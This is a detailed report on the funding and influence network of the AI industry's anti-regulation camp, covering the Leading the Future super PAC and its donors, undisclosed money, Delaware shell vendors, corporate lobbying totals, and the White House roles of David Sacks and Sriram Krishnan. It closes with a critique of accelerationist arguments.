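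Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centers, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Its best-known target is Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote an AI regulation bill and then ran for Congress. The group called the bill "uninformed". Bores replied that he had a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade of experience in the industry. He also used the attack to raise money.

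### Five organisations, one pot of money

Leading the Future is the main committee in a group of five organisations. The figures below are from Citation Needed's tally in late November 2026. "Campaign spending" means independent expenditures, the money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

| Organisation | Role | Reported receipts | Campaign spending |
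|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Collects money and passes it on | $75.1 million | None |
| Think Big | Spends on Democrats | $5.5 million | $18.5 million |
| American Mission | Spends on Republicans | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centers | None | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

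Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future sent Think Big and American Mission $5 million each in December 2025 and again in February 2026. These transfers total $20 million, but the two committees have since spent $34.8 million and raised little themselves, so they must have received more.

Citation Needed puts the network's total receipts at $80.8 million, which is probably $5 million too high. It attributes about $75.9 million to outside donors. The other $5 million is in Think Big's receipts and equals one of the transfers from Leading the Future, so the tally seems to count the same money twice.

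Neither tracker is neutral. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, runs Citation Needed, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. But both take their figures from federal filings, and they agree on the large donors.

There is a good case for merging these five organisations into one node on a network map. Citation Needed describes them as a coordinated network, so they would probably count as one under a test of common control. Counted separately, they have ten possible ties, and the known transfers account for two of them, a density of 0.2. If Leading the Future also pays for Building the Future and Build American AI, the density is 0.4. Either figure would reflect how the donors' lawyers set up the group more than it would reflect alliances in the AI industry.

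### The crypto model

The design comes from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a huge sum and spent it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and to support allies and potential allies in both parties. It helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. It presumably also influenced candidates it never attacked, who saw what had happened to Brown and kept quiet.

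Besides their method, Fairshake and Leading the Future share a donor, Andreessen Horowitz, which was one of Fairshake's largest. Citation Needed reports that they also share a strategist. A map limited to groups with a position on AI would leave Fairshake out, even though its ties to Leading the Future are closer than many that the map would include.

Public First, the network on the AI safety side that Anthropic supports, has borrowed the same design, with separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both sides as one industry and says that they follow the crypto model. It puts their combined giving at more than $180 million, but that includes Anthropic's money, so it isn't a total for the opponents of regulation.

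Piper argues that the crypto playbook does not work for AI. One likely reason is that few voters had strong feelings about crypto, while many do about AI. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. According to Piper, Bores gained support after Leading the Future attacked him, although he lost.

### Three households

Almost all the disclosed money arrived on three days. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each on August 22, 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on September 12. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $12.5 million each on February 11, 2026. These three households gave $75 million, or 99% of the named gifts.

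The remaining gifts are much smaller. Ron Conway, who is often named alongside the larger donors, gave $500,000, less than 1% of the total. A company listed as "Perplex Ai Inc.", apparently the AI search company Perplexity, gave $100,000. Citation Needed attributes another $250,000 to a technology company or its people.

Several outlets, including Futurism, name Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a backer. If Lonsdale gave to these committees, he probably gave no more than $250,000, because the big donors account for nearly all the other money.

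Whether this is "OpenAI's super PAC" depends on whether one counts an executive's role in founding it or only the company's donations. QuitGPT, which organises a boycott of ChatGPT, claims in *Bleeding the Future* that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built it. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) notes that the AI companies have insisted they are independent of the political groups, and the filings list neither OpenAI nor Palantir among the large donors. But Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group. His role is a closer link than an executive's private donation, but it doesn't make OpenAI the funder.

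When the gifts are grouped by employer, Andreessen Horowitz accounts for about two thirds of the money and OpenAI for one third. This grouping takes some judgement, because the filing for Anna Brockman's half of the couple's gift names no employer. Andreessen Horowitz also holds a large stake in OpenAI, according to News Times, so both sets of donors have an interest in OpenAI's value. Bass made the same kind of argument about Moskovitz and Anthropic.

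The super PAC said the Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, but Greg Brockman has since told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees. Hashim and Irwin say that Transformer's reporting helped cause the backlash, which makes Transformer a participant in the story as well as a source.

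Hashim and Irwin cite Jay Carney, who works for Conway, as saying that Conway has regrets too. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September 2026. If the Brockmans don't give again, the only large donors left will be two partners at the same firm.

### The missing $64 million

Leading the Future has announced more than $140 million, but its federal filings show about $76 million. At least $64 million, or about 46% of the announced money, does not appear in them.

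Published totals vary because they mix money promised with money received. The launch announcement gave the fund's total as $100 million, but the filings show that it had received only $50 million by mid-September 2025. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) gives a total of more than $100 million, while Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) gives more than $125 million.

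News Times splits that $125 million into $25 million from the Brockmans and $100 million connected to a large venture capital firm, evidently Andreessen Horowitz. The filings show only half of that $100 million.

Pledges could explain the whole gap. The Brockmans' second $25 million and the venture firm's other $50 million total $75 million, which is more than the gap. If they do explain it, nothing is hidden, and $25 million of the announced money will probably never arrive.

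The venture firm's missing $50 million may also have gone to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. If it did, the nonprofit has received more than the super PACs have spent on all their candidates. Some of the money could also be in committees that work only in state elections, which report to state agencies instead of the FEC. Double counting could also explain the discrepancy, because adding up each committee's receipts counts transfers between committees twice.

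Build American AI's tax return for 2026 should eventually show the nonprofit's total income. Until then, treating $140 million as money in hand would repeat the Bull Moose Project's mistake with the Anthropic founders' pledge. An announced fund can still influence legislators before the money arrives, because they may fear a $140 million opponent without checking how much it actually has.

It is also unclear how much cash the group has left. Leading the Future had $51.1 million at the end of March. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put its reserve at $31 million in July. The whole network had reported $34 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

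Citation Needed shows the network with no cash left in late November. That would mean it had paid out about $34 million within weeks, but its campaign spending rose by only about $9 million between mid-October and late November. A gap in the tracker's data is a more likely explanation.

Super PACs disclose donations made around the election in a separate post-election report. The pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. filed its report, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), on December 3. It covers October 15 to November 23, the standard period for post-election reports. A gift to Leading the Future in those weeks would first become public a month after the vote.

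This matters most for Building the Future, which reported no donations through the end of September, began running advertisements in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. The money may have come from Leading the Future, which also funded the other committees, or from new donors. Voters who saw the advertisements may have had no way to find out who paid for them before voting.

MAGA Inc. reported paying out $170.7 million in less than six weeks, more than four times what Leading the Future's whole network spent on campaigns during the entire election cycle.

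### Whom the money helped

The network spent $37.3 million in 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats. The spending against Democrats came to $8.2 million, and all of it, to the nearest $100,000, went to advertisements against Bores.

The network that set out to punish supporters of regulation punished only one, Bores. Sledge found that the two AI networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which means about $13 million came from the side that supported him.

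The largest sum spent supporting any candidate was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Other candidates supported include the Democrats Jesse Jackson in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York and the Republican Julia Letlow in Louisiana, with between $1 million and $1.5 million spent on each.

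Much smaller sums can matter in a House primary. In Montana, a super PAC backed by Greg Brockman and others spent $877,000 on advertisements in a Republican race. Al Olszewski, who ran against the candidate it favoured, told News Times "I got crushed." But he lost by 30 points, and advertising alone probably doesn't explain a margin that large.

Some of the politicians the network supports have backed AI regulation. Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) points out that Think Big endorsed Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. Hashim and Irwin found $200,000 in support of Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

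These choices make more sense as an attempt to win goodwill than as an attempt to fill Congress with opponents of regulation, since Fairshake also spent on potential allies. Either way, support from Think Big is poor evidence of a politician's views, and a map should not count every recipient as a member of the network.

Sledge also found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That may be right, but safe seats are also a sensible place to buy goodwill, because a candidate who is sure to win will vote on AI bills whichever party controls Congress.

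### The companies in Delaware

The filings are least informative about who ultimately receives the money. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. Its summary of the complaint, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), accuses them of using shell companies to conceal how they spend their money.

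Think Big had paid 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs started spending millions on advertisements, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both are Delaware corporations whose official addresses are mail centers.

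By late October, more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge. Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending up to mid-October at $28.4 million, so nearly all the committees' campaign spending seems to have gone through those companies.

These companies obscure who made the advertisements, bought the airtime and sent the messages to voters, but not who donated. The Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gifts are on record with dates and amounts, wherever the money went later.

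Campaign Legal Center says that a committee may not use a shell company to avoid naming the vendors who do the actual work. The case is much weaker if Lantern and Summit Ridge are real agencies that hire subcontractors. The complaint's evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because a new firm with a mail center for an address is unlikely to supply every service a multimillion-dollar campaign needs. The complaint is still an allegation by an advocacy group, and Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment from The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis.

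Campaign Legal Center guesses at two motives. Vendors may want to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or they may fear losing business from one party if they openly work for a group that helps both.

The practice isn't limited to AI. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and against the Texas congressional candidate Brandon Herrera, whose 2026 campaign sent more than 99% of its disbursements to a single entity. None of the three complaints concerns Public First's super PACs, but those super PACs still may not name all their vendors. A fair comparison would check their payments in the same way.

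A network map mainly loses the ties between groups that hire the same people. A consultant who works for several committees may know more about their plans than a donor does. If Think Big's advertising agency also worked for Fairshake or for one of Meta's committees, the filings would not show it.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI also tries to persuade the public. Citation Needed says it runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising against stricter regulation, and presents the results as broad public support for the industry's agenda.

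In the best-known allegation, QuitGPT, citing a Wired article, accuses Leading the Future of paying people on TikTok to stir up fear of an AI race with China. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, makes much the same argument about China in public, but viewers may not have known that someone paid for the videos. If the payments came from Build American AI and the videos named no candidate, the FEC filings would probably not include them.

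A payment to an influencer is better evidence of a coordinated campaign than a shared donor or similar vocabulary, because the payer and the influencer have agreed on what the influencer will say. If Wired's account is right, the industry side has the kind of ties that Wang tried to use biographical details to establish for the AI safety side.

QuitGPT, which wants politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, makes other charges that need more caution. It says that the super PAC allegedly ran a fake account called "Jonathan Doomer" to make activists look violent, and that it funded Acutus, a site where AI systems pose as human journalists. The funding claim goes further than the headline of the article QuitGPT links to, which says only that the super PAC "appears to be using" the site.

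### Meta's committees and Innovation Council Action

Through its own political operation, Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both support another super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

These committees and Leading the Future do not seem to share a large donor. Three households gave nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money, so any contribution from Meta would have to be small, or an undisclosed one to Build American AI. Innovation Council Action, another political group on the industry's side, is neither one of the five organisations in Leading the Future's network nor one of its main donors. It is therefore a separate organisation, but the two could still share an undisclosed donor.

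Shared recipients do not help much either. The races that Citation Needed lists as Leading the Future's largest are all for Congress, while two of Meta's super PACs focus on policy in particular states. Groups that work on different elections may have no candidates in common even if they plan together. The payments to the Delaware companies make shared consultants very hard to find.

Judged by donations alone, the industry's super PACs form at least two clusters, but Marc Andreessen connects them. He is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, and since 2008 he has been on the board of Meta (then Facebook), the company behind the other cluster.

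The definition of a tie could change the map's density considerably. Suppose the map has three nodes: Leading the Future's whole network, all of Meta's state super PACs, and the committee that Meta shares with Google. If only a shared donor counts as a tie, the two Meta nodes are linked and Leading the Future has no ties, so one of the three possible ties exists and the density is 0.33. Suppose a tie also exists when a donor to one committee sits on the board of another committee's funder. Andreessen, who donated to Leading the Future and sits on Meta's board, then links it to both other nodes, and the density rises to 1.

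Both maps contain the same committees and money. A researcher who used the broader rule would also have to apply it to AI safety, and so count links such as Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board while he worked for Open Philanthropy.

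## Which think tanks, trade groups and officials are tied to the same funders?

Marc Andreessen, whose seat on Meta's board connects two sets of super PACs, also advises the president. A former partner at his firm helped write the White House's AI policy, and the firm's chief lobbyist takes calls from the officials who make that policy.

Ties through lobbying and government appointments are fairly easy to trace, because companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying and most appointments are public. The largest gaps are in the funding of think tanks and trade associations, which disclose much less about who pays them.

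### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spends more on federal lobbying than any other technology company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts its 2025 total at $26.3 million, compared with $17.9 million for Amazon and $13.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company. (The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.) Meta's spending has stayed near that rate, at $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

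The AI companies spend less, but their budgets are growing faster. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, a record for each. Both broke those records the next quarter, when their combined spending was about double that of a year earlier, according to Quartz (2026).

The table shows figures for that second quarter from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Where the two disagree, the Axios figure is lower.

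| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.57 million or $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million or about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| ByteDance and TikTok's US joint venture | $1.88 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet (trade association) | $440,000 |
| Snap | $240,000 |
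| X | $190,000 |
| NetChoice (trade association) | $60,000 |

The gap for Alphabet is too big to come from rounding. Issue One may have included other Alphabet businesses or added outside lobbying firms' reports to the company's own. A company that employs its own lobbyists already includes outside firms' fees in its total, so adding the firms' reports would count that money twice.

The same thing may have happened in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for that earlier quarter, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total, provided the watchdog counted both quarters the same way.

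These totals include lobbying on issues other than AI regulation. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that the five biggest companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy. Issue One says that Meta sought legal immunity from child-safety claims in the Kids Online Safety Act, and the same $5.99 million would include any lobbying for that.

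Bloomberg Government tried to separate AI lobbying from other lobbying and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Amazon spent more than Google on lobbying overall but was not in the top three for AI, so ranking companies by total lobbying budget gives the wrong order for AI.

The money also comes from companies that disagree with one another. Anthropic supplied part of the $7.5 million reported in an article by the Project On Government Oversight, and it outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of the year. Yet Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

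Crediting all of Anthropic's lobbying to AI safety would be just as wrong. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June, its models became unavailable, and it rushed to negotiate. Some of its record lobbying spending that quarter presumably went toward making its products available again. Nisbet had the same problem when he counted the entire lobbying budgets of General Electric and BP as support for a climate bill.

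### Andreessen Horowitz and the phone

Andreessen Horowitz spends much less on lobbying than Meta. Its quarterly spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TipRanks, when Meta spent $5.8 million. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of profiles by a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says the firm spent only $100,000 in 2024. That figure probably leaves out some of the firm's filings, since otherwise its quarterly spending would have risen about fortyfold within a year.

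The firm's access seems out of proportion to either sum. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that leading White House officials and senior Republican staff in Congress now routinely consult the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider a step that could affect AI companies. They call Collin McCune, the head of government affairs, who had explained the firm's support for Leading the Future.

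The evidence for this comes from accounts by current and former aides, which lobbying reports couldn't confirm because they don't list phone calls. Still, the accounts suggest that spending is a poor measure of influence here, since the firm pays nothing beyond McCune's salary when an official calls McCune for advice.

Shared consultants appear in lobbying reports but not in the super PACs' filings. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Issue One found that 31 of them came from outside firms that represent at least two of the six companies. A map could link any two companies that share a lobbying firm.

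Such a map would link the two sides, since Anthropic is one of the six companies. If a single lobbying firm worked for all six, projection would create all 15 possible ties, including those between Anthropic and both OpenAI and Meta. Lobbying firms often take competing clients, so a shared firm is better evidence that information could pass between companies than that they are allies.

### Who has asked for a federal override?

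NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) clearly pass the test for the industry side, because both trade associations signed the January letter asking Congress to override certain state AI laws. NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, so the companies at the top of the lobbying table fund the cause through both their own lobbyists and their dues.

Nobody outside can say how much they pay in dues, because neither the association nor its members have to publish the amounts.

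TechNet and NetChoice spent $500,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about a twelfth of what Meta spent alone. That comparison understates NetChoice's role, because the group is best known for suing states over their internet laws, and lobbying reports don't include the cost of lawsuits. Brulle's estimates from web pages also left out that cost.

Other groups are harder to place. Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, has opposed AI bills in several states. So has the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed at its launch in 2025. But a group belongs on the map only if it has asked Congress to override state AI legislation, which is different from opposing a bill in Albany or Sacramento.

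Some companies have themselves lobbied to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers "onerous". OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure for months, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. They argued that a patchwork of state laws could slow the AI boom and give China an edge. Andreessen called the patchwork "a startup killer" and said federal legislation was essential for "Little Tech", his name for small technology companies.

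Google is a large company, so the order brought together companies that Andreessen otherwise presents as opponents. The Climate and Development Lab would count them as a coalition if they often lobbied for the same things, but one order isn't enough to show that they do.

### Think tanks, professors and public comments

The think tanks R Street and Alliance for the Future both signed the January letter. Most such organisations are charities, and outsiders cannot calculate what share of a charity's income comes from technology companies or venture capitalists unless the charity volunteers the information.

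Some groups voluntarily disclose part of their donor information. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, publishes a list of supporters that includes large technology companies. A list of names is enough to map ties and calculate what Brulle called a donor's relative degree, but calculating relative strength requires amounts. The map would show the same ties whether ITIF received 5% or 50% of its budget from these companies.

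The other way to find the money is to start with the donors and look at the grants that foundations publish. This works for older conservative and libertarian donors such as the Koch foundations, which have long supported the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Charles and David Koch also founded Americans for Prosperity, which organised the January letter. A map of grants would therefore tend to show ties that predate AI lobbying by decades, but little of what a venture capital firm gives.

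The boundary rule is also hard to apply to Mercatus, because its scholars publish under their own names. A researcher who asks Congress for an override may not be speaking for the centre. Counting every scholar's opinion as the institution's would put many universities on both maps.

Academics have industry ties too, and some of these are easier to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a 2024 article in which seventeen authors argued that highly committal AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them worked for or had founded companies that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't specify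 which.

This was a real lapse, because readers of a political article should know who stands to gain from it. Casper and colleagues go further and call the ties "conveniently hidden", but the founders of well-known companies are not hard to identify, and the group included some of the field's most prominent researchers.

Andreessen Horowitz's link to the article is indirect. The firm has invested in World Labs, Databricks and Anyscale, and each company has a founder among the article's seventeen authors. Links that indirect would connect most of Silicon Valley to the firm. Asking for strong evidence also isn't the same as asking for a federal override, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for "evidence-based" policy as one bloc.

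Research has found that a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. A map that counted every such link would include most of the field, including many people who study AI safety.

Critics often infer from ties like these that industry controls the evidence regulators see. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They gathered the public comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, form letters and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had annotated by hand.

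Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were flooding regulators with technical evidence. The researchers concluded that public comments alone offer little sign of industry controlling the information.

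The word "alone" matters in that conclusion because the study counted trade associations separately from businesses, so a company that left the citations to its association would appear to cite little. Comments are also the most open route to a regulator, so they give a well-connected company the least advantage. The calls to McCune would not show up in any of the 40 files.

### David Sacks

David Sacks, who supplied the slogan for the charge against AI safety, was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House and remained one while he worked there. He founded the firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In December 2024, Trump named him adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a "special government employee", a temporary status that let him keep some private business interests.

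Sacks had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. A New York Times investigation counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Craft's investments include the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to Revolving Door Project's profile of Sacks.

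Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive the rule. The Lever quotes a March 2025 memo that waived any conflict for David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, on "particular matters of general applicability" to digital assets, meaning policies that affect the industry as a whole. The White House also waived restrictions on his AI investments. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous analysis, and compared them to a pardon issued in advance.

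Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His lawyers said that Congress had designed the status to bring in people from business, and that the Times had played down similar conflicts among advisers to Democrats. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* reports that his lawyers also denied that he had influenced procurement or advanced particular companies' interests.

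The count of 449 companies is less informative than it seems, because many technology companies now have some tie to AI and a venture fund may own a small stake in each. According to the Times, Sacks's filings omit the value of what he kept and the dates he sold the rest. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether he profited or check his claim that he lost money.

The stronger point against him is that he worked on policies that affected companies he partly owned. He helped shape the December order against state AI laws, an order Silicon Valley executives had wanted for months. Bass argued that Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic compromises the groups Moskovitz funds. Whatever his motives, an official who works on policies that affect his own investments has a more direct conflict of interest than a donor does.

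In a September 2025 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130 days his status allowed. He left the post in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time. Mitchell (2026) notes in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks didn't serve the days consecutively, which would explain how 130 days could stretch over more than a year. Neither the letter nor the Times article is an official finding that he broke a rule.

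### Sriram Krishnan

Sriram Krishnan joined Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021 and left in November 2024. A month later, Trump announced that Krishnan would advise the White House on AI. Krishnan has said that Sacks recruited him.

According to Revolving Door Project, Krishnan helped draft three documents while in the White House: the AI Action Plan, the order against state laws, and the National AI Policy Framework, which set out what the administration wanted from Congress. In March 2026 the White House published the framework, and Build American AI began urging Congress to adopt it. By then, the founders of Krishnan's old firm were the largest donors to the super PAC affiliated with Build American AI.

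This is the best-documented link between an industry funder and a policy. A former partner at the firm helped write the policy, the firm's lobbyist advised officials on such matters, and a group allied with its founders campaigned for the result. This doesn't show that the firm changed the outcome, because an administration that already wanted light regulation would hire people like Krishnan and call people like McCune anyway.

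There is also evidence that access had limits. An order against state laws stalled the first few times Sacks proposed it, according to NPR. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied at Mar-a-Lago against Sacks's policies and called for a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence. In May 2026, Krishnan helped broker an agreement for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Many AI safety groups want the government to have that kind of access.

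Krishnan left in June 2026, though Sacks said he would remain an "outside adviser". Krishnan planned to start an institution to keep influencing AI policy, according to The Next Web. He is also raising an AI investment fund of about $500 million, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.

The Revolving Door Project is hostile to Krishnan, but its profile lists no ethics finding against him. His arrangement since June may deserve closer attention than the earlier one, because an informal adviser doesn't ordinarily file the disclosures that Sacks had to file. If Krishnan advises the administration while he invests in AI companies, the public may learn little about his advice or his investments.

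A map that counts Krishnan's old job as a tie must also count the old jobs of people linked to AI safety. Senator Blumenthal's fellow, who came from OpenAI and was paid by the Horizon Institute, would then link the Senate to both organisations. A simple network map gives both men's ties the same weight, even though Krishnan drafted national policy and the fellow worked for a single senator.

### Three campaigns and one council

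Sacks and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) announced the council's first appointments on March 25. Issue One, which uses a different name for the council, lists Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison among the new advisers.

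Sacks is also linked to Innovation Council Action, an industry campaign group that launched in March 2026 with his endorsement and promised to spend $100 million on the midterms. In November, Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah filing that lists the group's three directors. Two are executives at Sacks' venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, where Mark Woolway is president and Brian Murray is chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors.

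Craft said that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. That may be true, but a shared director counts as a tie in any capacity. Otherwise any foundation could remove its staff from a map of ties by calling their board seats personal. Hashim writes for Transformer, so he has the same interest noted earlier, but anyone can look up the filing.

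The $100 million never appeared. The group set up a PAC but dissolved it without raising or spending anything, and Hashim found no record of gifts to other PACs. It has since registered a lobbyist and sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News at which the Pentagon's Emil Michael spoke. The group would have almost no weight on a map based on campaign money, but it would sit next to one of the president's advisers on a map of directors.

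Leading the Future, Meta's committees and Innovation Council Action have no large donor in common on the public record, so a map based on shared donors has none of the three possible ties between them. But Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Sacks each connect one of the three to the council. If shared membership counts as a tie, all three ties exist and the density rises from 0 to 1.

Shared membership of the president's advisory council is weak evidence of a political network. The president chose the members, so the ties may reflect his taste in advisers more than any alliance among them. Andreessen and Zuckerberg already knew each other from Meta's board, and the council can only make recommendations. Still, critics of AI safety have treated weaker links, such as an old account on an effective altruist forum, as proof of a network.

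### Accelerationism, paid and unpaid

Many people on this side share a set of ideas as well as an interest. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", holds that people should speed up technological progress, especially in AI. It began on Twitter in 2022 as a joke mocking effective altruism, but many of its followers came to take it seriously. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos.

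Verdon's version starts from thermodynamics. Living things capture energy and use it up, and intelligent ones do so especially well, so on this view the spread of intelligence continues something the universe already tends to do. He concludes that trying to stop it is futile and wrong. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that trying to stop it is wrong, just as the tendency of stars to burn out doesn't give anyone a duty to help that happen.

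Andreessen gave a more conventional argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay he published on his firm's website in October 2023. He writes that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that lasting growth must come from technology, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. In his view, free markets are the best way to produce technology, and AI could speed up progress in all other technologies. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he regards as enemies, though he says that the people who hold them are not bad.

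"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" claims that slowing AI down leads to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The argument deserves an answer because delay does have victims. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million preventable deaths.

But the same arithmetic can also support delay. If a year of extra safety research lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. The two camps can agree that both delay and haste may kill people, but they disagree about how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it. The manifesto contains no estimate of either.

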